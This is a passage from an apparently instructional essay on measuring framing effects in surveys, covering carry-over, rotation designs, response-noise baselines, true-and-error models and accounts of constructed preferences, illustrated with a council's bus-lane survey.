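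In the second study, students with a higher need for cognition did answer more consistently. In the disease problem, 79 percent of them were consistent, compared with 65 percent of those with lower scores. But the wording swayed both groups' first answers equally, so the more reflective students were no better at resisting framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir think these students were better at noticing, when the problem came up again, that they might contradict themselves. They call the resulting consistency "an artifact of sorts."

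One such student might read about deaths first, choose the gamble, and choose it again an hour later when the wording is about lives saved. Another might read about lives saved first and choose the certain program both times. Both would seem to have settled preferences, but the order in which they read the two versions may have determined which program they preferred.

People who see both versions side by side can still be swayed by which one comes first. In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues had 1,846 people answer both framings of a dozen problems, either side by side or at least 24 hours apart. People were more consistent when they saw the versions together. In a separate study, putting the gain version first on the page made people more likely to choose the certain option in both versions. The researchers conclude that people settled on an answer to the first version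 and made the second answer match it.

### Do respondents see through the design?

Psychologists have often avoided within-person designs for a different reason. They worry that respondents will guess the hypothesis and answer to fit it. Lambdin and Shaffer tested this by showing 72 psychology students both versions of three well-known problems and asking what the researcher hoped to find. Even with lenient marking, only 32 percent guessed correctly for the disease problem, 7 percent for a child custody case and 3 percent for a pair of lotteries. The students could do the task, since 88 percent identified the hypothesis in a simple practice example. Specialists overestimated how obvious the hypotheses were. Of 46 members of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, 54 percent rated the custody case "completely transparent."

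Most ordinary respondents would presumably do no better, since nobody tells them to look for a hypothesis. But carry-over can occur even if they don't work out what the study is testing, because they only have to remember choosing the safe program.

Lambdin and Shaffer gave both versions of the disease problem to 89 students. A majority favored the certain program in one version and the gamble in the other, whether they counted all answers or only first answers. They therefore argue that the two designs, showing each person one version or showing each person both, may be more interchangeable than many researchers think. Their data support this for which option the majority chose, but not for the size of the effect. The gap was 49 points among first answers and 28 among all answers, and their counts imply a gap of only about 8 points among second answers.

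### Both framings in separate sessions

Carry-over should weaken if the second framing comes days or weeks later. The procedure is the same, except that the researcher must match each person's answers across sessions and accept that some people won't return.

Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), in *A New Look at Framing Effects*, gave 102 people both framings of several problems in two sessions a week apart. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, need for cognition was unrelated to whether people in this study showed a framing effect. This fits their explanation, because reflective people lose their advantage if they don't notice that the problems are equivalent.

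Lawson and colleagues' results complicate this account. People who scored well on numeracy, or on a test of cognitive reflection that rewards checking a tempting first answer, were more consistent even when they saw the framings on different days. These tests measure skill, whereas need for cognition measures how much someone enjoys thinking. A numerate person may work out that 400 deaths leave 200 survivors the first time they read the problem, and so be less susceptible to its framing.

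Over longer gaps between sessions, people also change their answers for reasons other than framing. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) found that between 10 and 20 percent of people reversed their judgment on each of three dilemmas after about a week, even though the framing was the same. A researcher who changes the framing between sessions will count such reversals as framing effects unless some respondents get the same framing twice.

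Landy (2023) brought 134 students back after about two weeks and still found a large difference between their moral judgments in the two sessions. But Landy varied how the students had to answer, not the wording, so the result shows only that an effect of how a researcher asks can remain despite a two-week gap.

### Rotating more than two framings

Four framings can come in 24 different orders. A *Latin square*, a grid in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column, lets the researcher use only four of them. The council could assign residents at random to these groups:

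| Group | Asked first | Asked second | Asked third | Asked fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Every framing comes first in one group, second in another and so on, so none has an overall advantage from its position. In this square, each framing also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. A simpler square that starts with A B C D and shifts each new row by one place would put B directly after A in three of the four groups.

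Rotation spreads carry-over evenly across the framings but doesn't remove it. LeBoeuf and Shafir balanced the order of their two framings, but the second answers still reduced the overall gap to 14 points. *How information frame influences risky decisions* (Levin, Johnson and Davis, 1987) reports a similar result with three framings. People received a series of gambles in successive booklets, which gave the chance of winning, the chance of losing, or both. The first booklets showed a significant framing effect, but the three booklets together showed none. Levin, Johnson and Davis concluded that the initial framing keeps influencing people after the wording changes.

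Carry-over may also be stronger in one direction than in the other, in which case averaging over the orders will not remove its effect from the comparison. *When good is stickier than bad* examines this possibility for gain and loss framings presented in sequence.

A researcher can avoid most of this by rotating the framings across different questions. If the council had four street projects to ask about, Group 1 could see the bus lane question in framing A, a bike lane question in framing B, and so on through the square. Every resident would see all four framings without answering the same question twice.

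LeBoeuf and Shafir's first study had this advantage because each student answered several different problems, each in only one framing. They scored each student by the share of answers that went the way the framing favored. Students unaffected by the wording would have averaged 0.50, but the actual average was 0.63. This score can't show whether a student would have answered any particular question differently in its other framing.

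### Both framings in one question

The last option is to put both descriptions into one balanced question and ask it once. A respondent who reads that 200 of the 600 people will live and 400 will die has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. In the first booklets of the 1987 experiment, people rated gambles lower when the chances of winning and losing were both stated than when only the chance of winning was, and higher than when only the chance of losing was.

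In *Political Preference Formation*, a 2004 article in the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientist James Druckman found that framing effects were much weaker, and often disappeared, when participants also received the opposite framing. Discussion with people who had read the other version had a similar result. A split ballot may therefore overstate the influence of wording in an election campaign, where people often hear both sides describe an issue. It is a better guide to situations where people hear only one framing, such as when a patient hears one sentence from one doctor.

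A researcher can't tell from a balanced question alone whether the answer depends on the framing. If 55 percent of respondents express support, it could have been 40 or 70 percent under a one-sided wording. Respondents also may not have combined the two descriptions into one view. LeBoeuf and Shafir think that people who know both framings usually feel pulled back and forth between them. Half of the respondents should get the descriptions in one order and half in the other.

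### A rule for choosing

Researchers can use a split ballot to measure how much wording changes a total. To find out how many people switch, and which people, they can put both framings to the same respondents in separate sessions, far enough apart that respondents are unlikely to remember their answers but close enough that their circumstances haven't changed. If researchers want a usable answer rather than a test, they can ask one balanced question. With three or more framings and several questions of the same kind, they can rotate the framings across the questions.

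Any study that asks the same person twice should choose the first framing at random. The researcher can then compare the gap between framings among first answers with the gap among second answers. If the two gaps are about equal, there is little sign of carry-over. If the second is much smaller, the first is the better estimate of the framing effect, and the share of people who gave matching answers probably overstates how many respondents are consistent.

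The council mainly wants to know whether its wording could decide the result, so it should give each resident one of the four framings. If it also wants to know how many residents would switch answers, it can contact some of them again a few weeks later, giving most a different framing and the rest the same one.

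## Separating a framing effect from response noise

Suppose the council asks some residents about the bus lane again, and 28 percent of those who get a different framing change their answer. That figure alone can't show whether the wording mattered. If 25 percent of the residents who got the same framing twice also changed their answer, nearly all of the changes would have happened anyway. The 25 percent is the *same-framing baseline*, the rate at which answers change when a researcher repeats a question in the same framing.

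### How often answers change on their own

Respondents often change their answers even when the framing stays the same. According to *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), which draws on 59 surveys, survey researchers have found for at least 75 years that about a quarter of respondents answer differently when asked the same question twice. This happens even when nothing relevant has changed and people don't remember the first question. In the paper's experiments, as the trade publication PPC Land describes them, both questions come in one survey with several unrelated questions in between, so respondents have only moments to change their minds.

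Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies in which people chose between two profiles, such as political candidates who differed in several features. When an identical pair came up again moments later, people picked the same profile only about 75 percent of the time. Coin flips would have agreed 50 percent of the time. Clayton and colleagues say such choices are noisier than ordinary survey questions, although Jenke and King's figure for surveys in general is about the same. (King is an author of both papers.)

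Moral judgments aren't much steadier. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They rated six such dilemmas on a seven-point scale and rated them again about a week later, with the characters' names changed to make the repetition less obvious. On average, 49 percent gave a dilemma a different rating the second time, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

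Some of these people might have changed their minds after thinking the matter over, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third session. A considered change of mind should usually last, but those who had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it again. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found similar stability in answers to two questionnaires about general moral views, so dilemmas don't seem to be a special case.

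So if a researcher presents two framings of a dilemma a week apart and 14 percent of people reverse their judgment, there is no sign of a framing effect. The comparison is fair only if the baseline comes from similar people, after the same delay and with the same number of questions in between. Even then, people may recognize an identical question more easily than a reworded one and repeat their old answer from memory. That would make the baseline too low and the framing effect look too large. (Language models need a baseline too, since their answers can vary between runs.)

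### True preferences and errors

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has developed a way to estimate how much of the switching between framings is noise, called *true and error theory*. In the version in Birnbaum and Bahra's *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (2012), a person has a fixed true preference on each question during one block of trials. Each time the question comes up, the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, which is less than one half. Errors on different occasions are independent.

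A response error can be any slip between reading the question and recording the answer. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, mentions misreading an option, forgetting how good the first option seemed while evaluating the second, and pressing the wrong button. Birnbaum compares these errors to mistakes in judging weights. People who lift a 100-gram coin and a 105-gram coin once each have about a 20 percent chance of judging the lighter one heavier, but nobody would conclude that they think 100 is larger than 105.

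Two answers to the same question differ if the person makes exactly one error, on either the first occasion or the second:

P(answers differ) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

The true preference drops out of the formula, so a researcher can estimate the error rate without knowing what anyone really prefers. If b is the same-framing baseline, then

e = (1 − √(1 − 2b)) / 2

When 32 percent of repeated answers differ, the error rate e is 0.2. Jenke and King's figure of 25 percent would imply that people give the wrong answer about 15 percent of the time. Clayton and colleagues use a model of the same form, in which a respondent reports the opposite of the true preference with some probability below one half.

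Birnbaum and Bahra apply the method to choices in which one gamble is plainly better. In one urn, 90 of 100 tickets pay $96, 5 pay $14 and 5 pay $12. In the other, 85 pay $96, 5 pay $90 and 10 pay $12. The first urn gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given prize, and a better chance of reaching some, so choosing the second is a violation of dominance. To explain the analysis, Birnbaum and Bahra invent several people who each face two problems of this kind in each of 20 blocks:

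| Person | Blocks with two violations | Blocks with one | Blocks with none | Observed violations | Estimated e | True rate of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 | 9 | 9 | 33% | 0.34 | Compatible with 0% |
| Joe | 4 | 4 | 12 | 30% | 0.11 | About 24% |
| Jill | 13 | 6 | 1 | 80% | 0.19 | Compatible with 100% |

Jane violates dominance slightly more often than Joe, but she may never truly prefer the worse gamble. Her two answers disagree in 9 of 20 blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.34. Someone with that error rate who always preferred the better gamble would choose the worse one both times in a block with probability 0.34², or about 0.12. That predicts about 2.3 such blocks out of 20, and Jane had 2.

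Joe is much more consistent within each block. With an error rate of 0.11, he should make two errors in the same block only about once in 80 blocks, yet 4 of his 20 blocks contain two violations each. Noise is a very unlikely explanation (p < 0.001). A better explanation is that he really did prefer the worse gamble in about a quarter of the blocks, perhaps because he learned to spot the better gamble as the study went on.

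The model can also fail to fit the data. A fourth invented person, Jake, violates dominance only on the first problem in 2 of his 20 blocks and only on the second in 14. If the two problems have equal error rates, the two kinds of disagreement should be about equally common. And since e is below one half, fewer than half of the blocks should show any disagreement, but 16 do.

The real participants were 102 students, and the median student violated dominance 69 percent of the time. Sixty-seven of the students had more blocks with two violations than with none. Errors alone can't produce that pattern in someone who prefers the better gamble, as long as the error rate is below one half.

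### How many people really switch between framings?

The same reasoning works for two framings. Someone whose true preference is the same under both will still give different answers with probability b. Someone whose true preference switches will give different answers with probability 1 − b, because a single error hides the switch. If s is the share of people who truly switch, and both framings have the same error rate, then

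observed share who change = (1 − s)b + s(1 − b)

s = (observed share who change − b) / (1 − 2b)

For the council, with 28 percent changing and a baseline of 25 percent, the estimate is 6 percent. With a baseline of 10 percent, it would be 22.5 percent. Subtracting the baseline would give 3 and 18 percent, which are too low because noise hides some real switches as well as creating false ones.

Many studies have no baseline. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students answered each version of the disease problem once, and 21 percent switched in the predicted direction while 7 percent switched the other way. It is still possible to estimate e from these figures by making three assumptions: that both versions have the same error rate, that nobody truly switches in the opposite direction, and that there is no carry-over. Then

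predicted switches: s(1 − e)² + (1 − s)e(1 − e) = 0.21

opposite switches: se² + (1 − s)e(1 − e) = 0.07

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves s(1 − 2e) = 0.14. Solving both equations gives an e of about 0.09 and an s of about 0.17. By this estimate, 17 percent of the students truly switched, and about 14 percent showed that switch in their answers. Another 14 percent had the same preference under both versions but made one error, half in each direction. Noise therefore accounts for about half of the 28 percent who changed their answer, including a third of the predicted switches and almost all of the opposite ones.

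The assumptions matter a great deal, however. The four observed shares fit just as well if nobody made errors and 21 percent truly switched one way and 7 percent the other.

The assumption about carry-over is wrong for these students. The gap between versions was 32 points among their first answers, before carry-over was possible. If both groups have the same error rate e, errors multiply the true gap by 1 − 2e, which can only shrink it. So, apart from sampling error, at least 32 percent of students must have had preferences that depended on the version they read first. The 17 percent describes students' answers to both versions in one sitting, where the first answer influenced the second.

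### Asking each framing twice

With one answer under each of two framings, there are four possible combinations of answers. Their shares must add up to 100 percent, so the researcher has only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns. Three are the shares of people who truly prefer each combination (the fourth share follows from the other three), and two are the error rates for the two framings. No statistical method can recover five unknowns from three numbers without further assumptions.

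Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, recommend asking each question twice in the same session, with other questions in between. Four answers can form 16 patterns, which give 15 independent numbers. After the five unknowns, ten remain for testing whether the model fits at all. If R and S are the two options and e₁ and e₂ the error rates for the two questions, the chance that someone answers R to the first question and S to the second, both times, is

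p(RS)(1 − e₁)²(1 − e₂)² + p(RR)(1 − e₁)²e₂² + p(SS)e₁²(1 − e₂)² + p(SR)e₁²e₂²

Here p(RS) is the share of people who truly prefer R in the first question and S in the second, and the other shares are defined the same way. The last three terms are small when errors are rare, because each requires someone to make the same mistake twice.

Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca illustrate this with 107 people who chose between a safe and a risky gamble in two problems. In the first problem, the safe gamble gave a 20 percent chance of $48 and the risky one a 10 percent chance of $96, and both paid $4 otherwise. The second problem replaced an 80 percent chance of $4 with an 80 percent chance of $96 in both gambles. The two problems offer different gambles rather than two framings of one choice, but expected utility theory requires the same choice in both because the shared change cancels out, and the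 analysis is the same as for two framings. The table shows how many people gave each pair of answers the first time (rows) and the second time (columns).

| First time | Risky, risky | Risky, safe | Safe, risky | Safe, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, risky | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Risky, safe | 4 | 43 | 2 | 8 |
| Safe, risky | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Safe, safe | 1 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

The first time through, 57 people chose the risky gamble and then the safe one, while 7 did the opposite. Errors could produce that imbalance if they were more common in one direction. But 43 of the 57 gave the same inconsistent pair of answers again, which is hard to explain if the first pair was a slip. The best model without true inconsistency predicts that only 21 people would give that pair both times, even when people who prefer the safe gamble can have different error rates from those who prefer the risky one.

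Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca estimate that 65 percent of people truly preferred the risky gamble in the first problem and the safe one in the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 53 to 76 percent. The estimated error rates are 0.13 for the first problem and 0.12 for the second. The first rate can be checked by hand. When the first problem came up again, 24 of the 107 people (22 percent) changed their answer, and the baseline formula converts 22 percent to an error rate of 0.13.

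The same paper reanalyzes a comparison that does involve two equivalent framings. Two hundred people chose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $2 million, where both gambles paid $2 otherwise. They also saw both gambles with the chances split across separate lines, so that 11 percent became "10 percent" and "1 percent". The odds and prizes were the same, but the analysis rejected the hypothesis that people's true preferences were the same in both framings, even when it allowed four different error rates.

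The method relies on people being about equally careful. Suppose half of respondents never make an error and the other half err 20 percent of the time. The baseline will be 16 percent, which implies an error rate of about 0.09 and double errors in 0.8 percent of cases. But double errors will actually occur in 2 percent of cases, because the careless half makes all of them, and the excess will look like true inconsistency. Differences this large are realistic. Birnbaum reports a study in which 327 people made ten choices twice, and 183 of them changed at most one answer. Estimated error rates ran from 0.00 to 0.04 in that group and from 0.09 to 0.32 among the other 144 people.

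Repeated questions also have to be spaced so that the first answer doesn't influence later ones. In their second study, Birnbaum and Bahra put at least 107 other choices between repetitions, far more than most surveys could include.

### The same idea for rating scales

Ratings don't divide neatly into right and wrong answers, but a researcher can divide their variance instead. Imagine that three residents rate the bus lane from 0 to 10, twice under framing A (which begins with the parking spaces the plan would remove) and twice under framing B (which begins with those it would keep):

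| Resident | Framing A | Framing B | Average A | Average B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 9 | 9, 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4, 6 | 8, 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 5, 7 | 2 | 6 |

Statisticians divide the variation in the ratings into four parts. Residents disagree about the bus lane (person), B gets higher ratings than A on average (framing), B raises some residents' ratings more than others' (person-by-framing), and the same resident gives different ratings when asked the same framing again (residual).

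To separate them, start with the overall average of 6. Resident 1 averages 8, so the person part is +2, and framing A averages 5, so the framing part is −1. Together they predict a rating of 7 for Resident 1 under A. The actual average is 8, so the person-by-framing part is +1. The two ratings of 7 and 9 then leave residuals of −1 and +1. Squaring each part and adding it up over all 12 ratings gives the "sum of squares" column:

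| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Estimated variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 32 | 2 | 16 | (16 − 4) / 4 = 3.0 | 41% |
| Framing | 12 | 1 | 12 | (12 − 4) / 6 = 1.3 | 18% |
| Person by framing | 8 | 2 | 4 | (4 − 2) / 2 = 1.0 | 14% |
| Residual | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2.0 | 27% |

A mean square is the sum of squares divided by the degrees of freedom. The subtractions remove the noise in each average, and the divisor is the number of ratings in each average: four per person, six per framing and two per combination. The estimate for framing treats A and B as a sample from the many framings the council could have written. With only three residents, these numbers are much too uncertain to use, but the arithmetic is the same for 300 residents.

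The framing part measures how much the council's wording moves the town's average. The person-by-framing part measures how much that shift varies between residents, which a split ballot can't detect. The average shift is two points, but the framing doesn't affect Resident 1 and moves Resident 3 by four. If each resident had rated each framing only once, the council could not have separated this part from the residual, for the same reason that single answers can't separate true switches from errors.

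The correlation between sessions, a common measure of stability, depends on both how noisy the answers are and how much people differ. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation between ratings a week apart averaged 0.66, so roughly a third of the variance in ratings of a dilemma did not carry over from one week to the next. But a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the answers are noisy. Nitsch et al. (2022) attributed the low reliability of a measure of economic rationality to small differences between people rather than high measurement error. If everyone in town rated the bus lane between 5 and 6, even careful answers would correlate poorly between sessions.

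### Is it error, or does the preference itself vary?

Some researchers reject the idea that people have fixed preferences obscured by errors. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober analyzed choices with a model in which a person has many possible rankings of the options and draws one at random for each choice. On this view, a person answers the same question differently because their preference changed, not because they made an error. Their statistical test assumed that repeated choices are independent, so given how often a person chooses each option overall, the person's first answer to a question would not help predict the second.

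Birnbaum objected that errors are independent but choices are not. In the study of 327 people, 71 gave a different answer to one of the ten choices the second time. If the first and second answers had been independent across the whole sample, about 146 should have changed. True and error theory fitted all ten choices acceptably, while independence fitted none. This evidence is limited because, as Birnbaum acknowledges, people with different tastes would produce the same result even if each person's own answers were independent.

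Regenwetter and colleagues had 18 people answer the same questions 20 times each. Birnbaum found in their data that 15 of the 18 gave more similar answers in rounds closer together in time than in rounds further apart. If each person's answers were independent draws from an unchanging set of preferences, they should not show that pattern.

In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), who included Regenwetter, ran a different test on the same data, counting how often people changed their answer from one presentation of a question to the next. It rejected independence in about 3 percent of 540 cases, no more than expected by chance. They also criticized two newer tests of Birnbaum's because their false-alarm rates were unknown and their results could depend on which option the researcher coded as 1. The experiment had interleaved three sets of gambles, and no participant failed Birnbaum's tests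 on all three. Cha and colleagues could not see how a person's answers could be independent on every fourth question but not on the ones in between.

They also had a practical objection to true and error models. Ten questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so 20 rounds are far too few to estimate how common each one is. This is a serious problem for long questionnaires but not for two framings asked twice, which have only 16 patterns. I would not treat their result on independence as decisive, since a test on 20 answers can miss a slow drift.

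Fortunately, the baseline is useful whichever side is right. Suppose a person supports the bus lane with probability p under framing A and q under framing B, whether because of errors or because the preference varies. If the answers are independent given those probabilities, then

P(change between A and B) − average same-framing baseline = (p − q)²

The average is over the baselines for A and B, so the council would need to repeat both framings. If the difference is zero, the framing has no effect on that person's answers. But the difference is the square of the framing effect, so real effects are easy to miss. If someone supports the plan 80 percent of the time under A and 60 percent under B, the framing effect is 20 points, but they will change answers between framings 44 percent of the time, only 4 points above the average baseline of 40 percent.

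The dispute affects how to interpret the results. If errors explain the baseline, it makes sense to estimate how many people "truly" switch. But if preferences vary from moment to moment, a person may have no single true answer, and the framing changes how often they favor each option.

### When one question is noisier than another

Noise can also create a gap between framings. Suppose 80 percent of residents want the library to open on Sundays, and that they misreport this 5 percent of the time when the question is clear and 25 percent of the time when it contains a double negative. The clear wording will show 77 percent support and the confusing one 65 percent. A split ballot would find a 12-point gap. The wording caused that gap without changing anyone's preference. Asking each version twice would reveal the problem, because the baseline rate of changed answers would be about 10 percent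 for the clear question and 38 percent for the confusing one.

This is a particular risk when the two versions ask for different kinds of answer. *Task Sensitivity and Noise* (2023) compares choosing between two options with rating them. More people appear to prefer the better option when they choose than when they rate, typically because choices are more sensitive to differences in value and ratings are sometimes noisier. A researcher who switched between choices and ratings could mistake this difference for a change in what people want.

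The least noisy method isn't always the best, because collecting more answers can average out noise but can't remove a bias. *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, by Hey, Morone and Schmidt, compares choices between pairs of gambles with three ways of asking people to put a price on a gamble. It suggests that economists may do better with paired choices, even though they look relatively inefficient, because the more popular pricing methods are biased.

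Noise can produce a lopsided pattern that looks systematic. In experiments on *preference reversal*, many people choose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one, and far fewer do the opposite. Researchers have often taken that imbalance as proof that something other than chance is at work. In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga considers two bets used in several experiments: a 97 percent chance of £8 and a 31 percent chance of £32. If careless respondents price each bet at random between zero and its prize, the risky bet will get the higher price 87.5 percent of the time because its prize is larger. Most of those who chose the safe bet would then appear to reverse their preference. Braga doesn't conclude that chance explains the whole phenomenon, but the example shows that the number of opposite switches is a poor measure of noise when the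 response scale makes switches in one direction more likely.

Response noise can also bias estimates of individual preferences. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, a discussion paper from December 2025, estimates that ignoring errors on one common but complex task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50 percent. *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks* finds that noisy behavior correlates strongly with personal characteristics, so researchers may mistake one group's higher error rate for greater caution.

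Economists are debating whether noise explains the *common ratio effect*, one of the best-known violations of expected utility theory. People prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but they prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. Under expected utility theory, cutting both chances to a quarter also cuts the difference in value between the options to a quarter, so the same amount of noise changes more choices. If the noise follows a bell curve, someone who picks the sure $3,000 nine times out of ten would pick the $3,000 option only about 63 percent of the time in the second problem, even though their preferences haven't changed.

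McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that choices reveal little about the underlying preference unless researchers make strong assumptions about noise. They asked 900 people for valuations instead and found no systematic common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that valuations are also biased when choices are noisy. They apply a stricter test to existing data and find that the common ratio effect is still widespread.

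## Judging whether a preference was constructed by the question

Suppose the council measures its same-framing baseline and concludes that about a fifth of residents truly switch between two framings of the bus-lane question. The wording changed their answers, but that alone doesn't show that they had no view before the council asked. Some may have misread one version. Others may have taken a hint from its wording (information leakage), or may hold a view that only one version brought out. The rest may have a *constructed preference*, one formed while answering.

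The council should care whether residents misread the question or had no view, because a clearer question will recover what they think only if they had a view to begin with. If they didn't, the council must decide what to report instead.

### Four accounts of where answers come from

Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated the main views of preference with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) uses the joke to ask whether people report their values imperfectly, know them directly, or make them up while answering.

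Slovic, a psychologist, mostly sides with the third umpire, at least for important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People work out such answers rather than looking them up on a mental "master list". For example, they may take the option that is better on the most important feature, or start from a number in front of them and adjust it. How the question is asked affects which method they use. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade took a similar view in a 1999 article and proposed a "building code" for surveys, reasoning that if interviewers can't avoid helping to construct a preference, they should at least help respondents construct it well.

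The economist Charles Plott proposed instead that people discover their preferences. In a 1997 paper with Mikhail Myagkov, quoted in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), he wrote that people have consistent preferences but come to know them only "with thought and experience." If so, first answers to an unfamiliar question are poor evidence of what people prefer, and later answers should become more stable. Studies that repeat the same choices over several rounds give this some support. According to Benjamin and colleagues, later choices generally fit expected utility theory better, though in some studies only if people experience the outcomes of their gambles, and large departures from the theory usually remain.

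Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, argued in 2008 that psychologists had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, partly because they chose methods likely to produce construction. He held that people also have *inherent preferences*, stable dispositions that exist "even before being tested" and may lie dormant for years. On this account, someone could be disposed to like a motion-sensitive game controller before encountering one.

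Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agree with Simonson but think that most choices combine both kinds of preference. They point to a model by Tversky and Simonson in which the value of an option x, when a person chooses from a set S, is

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ g(x, S)

Here v(x) is what the option is worth to the person in any context, g(x, S) is what the context adds, and θ is the weight of the context. The same idea works for framings if S stands for the wording. The wording makes no difference when θ is zero, and it decides the answer when v is equal for both options. A person can therefore have a real preference and still switch answers if the preference is weak compared with the effect of the wording.

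### Why noise and construction can look alike

The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a fourth account in 1992. They argued that most people hold conflicting considerations on most political issues and answer an interviewer's question from whichever ones come to mind. Those depend partly on the question's wording and partly on what people have recently heard or thought about.

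A small calculation shows what this does to the line between noise and construction. Imagine a resident who thinks of three considerations about the bus lane and goes with the majority. If each one independently has a chance p of favoring the plan, then

P(support) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A resident with evenly mixed considerations has a p of 0.5 and supports the plan half the time. Asked again in the same words, this resident will give a different answer half the time, which looks like noise. Suppose framing A, which puts the lost parking spaces first, lowers p to 0.3, and framing B raises it to 0.7. The resident still forms an answer the same way, and the framings only change which considerations are likely to come up. But support is now 22 percent under A and 78 percent under B, which looks like construction.

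By comparison, a resident with nine favorable considerations for every unfavorable one supports the plan 89 percent of the time under A and 99 percent under B, if the framings change the odds by the same factors as before. On Zaller and Feldman's account, a firm opinion is a lopsided mix of considerations, and there is no sharp point at which a person begins to have a preference. People whose answers are noisy will also tend to show large framing effects.

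The tests below work best in order, since each one removes an explanation that could mislead the next.

### Rule out misunderstanding first

Cason and Plott showed in 2014 that a common procedure can measure a preference badly even when the researcher already knows what the preference is. They gave each participant a card redeemable for $2 and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. They then revealed a price drawn at random. If the random price was at least as high as the asking price, the participant sold the card at the random price. Otherwise, the participant redeemed it for $2.

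The best asking price is $2. A person who asks for $3 when the random price is $2.50 makes no sale and gets $2 instead of $2.50. Yet only about 17 percent of participants asked for an amount within five cents of $2. Many seem to have thought they would receive the price they wrote down, as in an ordinary sale, and so asked for more. On a second attempt, after seeing the result of the first, about 31 percent came within five cents.

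This mistake can produce what looks like a framing effect. Suppose the random price is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and M dollars. A person who expects to receive the asking price should ask for

(2 + M) / 2

which is $3 if the maximum is $4, and $5 if the maximum is $8. A researcher who didn't know what the card was worth might conclude that people had constructed its value from the range of prices. In fact everyone valued the card at $2, and some had misunderstood how the sale worked.

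The simplest safeguard is to include a practice question in the same format with a known right answer. The council could also ask residents what will happen to the street if it votes no, and check whether those who answer correctly still switch answers between framings. If the gap between framings disappears among them, there is little reason to explain it with theories of preference.

Training doesn't always help. Benjamin and colleagues, who studied hypothetical retirement investments, required participants to answer nearly all of the quiz questions correctly before continuing. They gave a randomly chosen half an extra lesson in probability. That half averaged 5.6 inconsistencies in their choices, compared with 6.0 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

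### Look for a consistent direction

If misunderstanding doesn't explain the switches, their direction may help show whether the question constructed the preference. People with an unclear view might switch either way, whereas an influence from the question should move most of them the same way. A lopsided pattern isn't enough, because a response scale can make errors more common in one direction, as Braga's example of careless pricing showed. The evidence is more convincing if a researcher can predict what will make the pattern shrink.

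Slovic describes a preference reversal experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 percent put a higher price on the one that could win 79 chips, including 87 percent of those who had chosen the other bet.

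Slovic and colleagues explained this by *scale compatibility*, the idea that a feature counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. People who must name a price pay more attention to how much money they could win. If so, prizes that aren't money should produce fewer reversals. When the researchers used prizes such as a week's pass to local movie theaters or a dinner for two, the rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

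The explanation also predicted reversals that didn't involve gambling. In another experiment, people considered two payments, $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. Seventy-four percent chose the earlier payment, but 75 percent put a higher cash value on the later one.

The gap can be larger when people have to fill in a number. In a problem about highway safety, 67 percent chose a program that saved more lives over one that saved fewer lives at a lower cost per life. Other people saw the same two programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make them equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the program that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people look for a reason when they choose, and saving more lives is an easy reason to give, while filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money.

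Changing the other options can have a similar effect. In the experiments reported in *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement*, people either chose between apartments or rated them. Some saw a wide range of rents and a narrow range of distances to campus, and others saw the reverse. Every condition included the same 25 apartments. The most expensive of these, which was also the closest to campus, ranked anywhere from the 28th to the 80th percentile depending on the condition.

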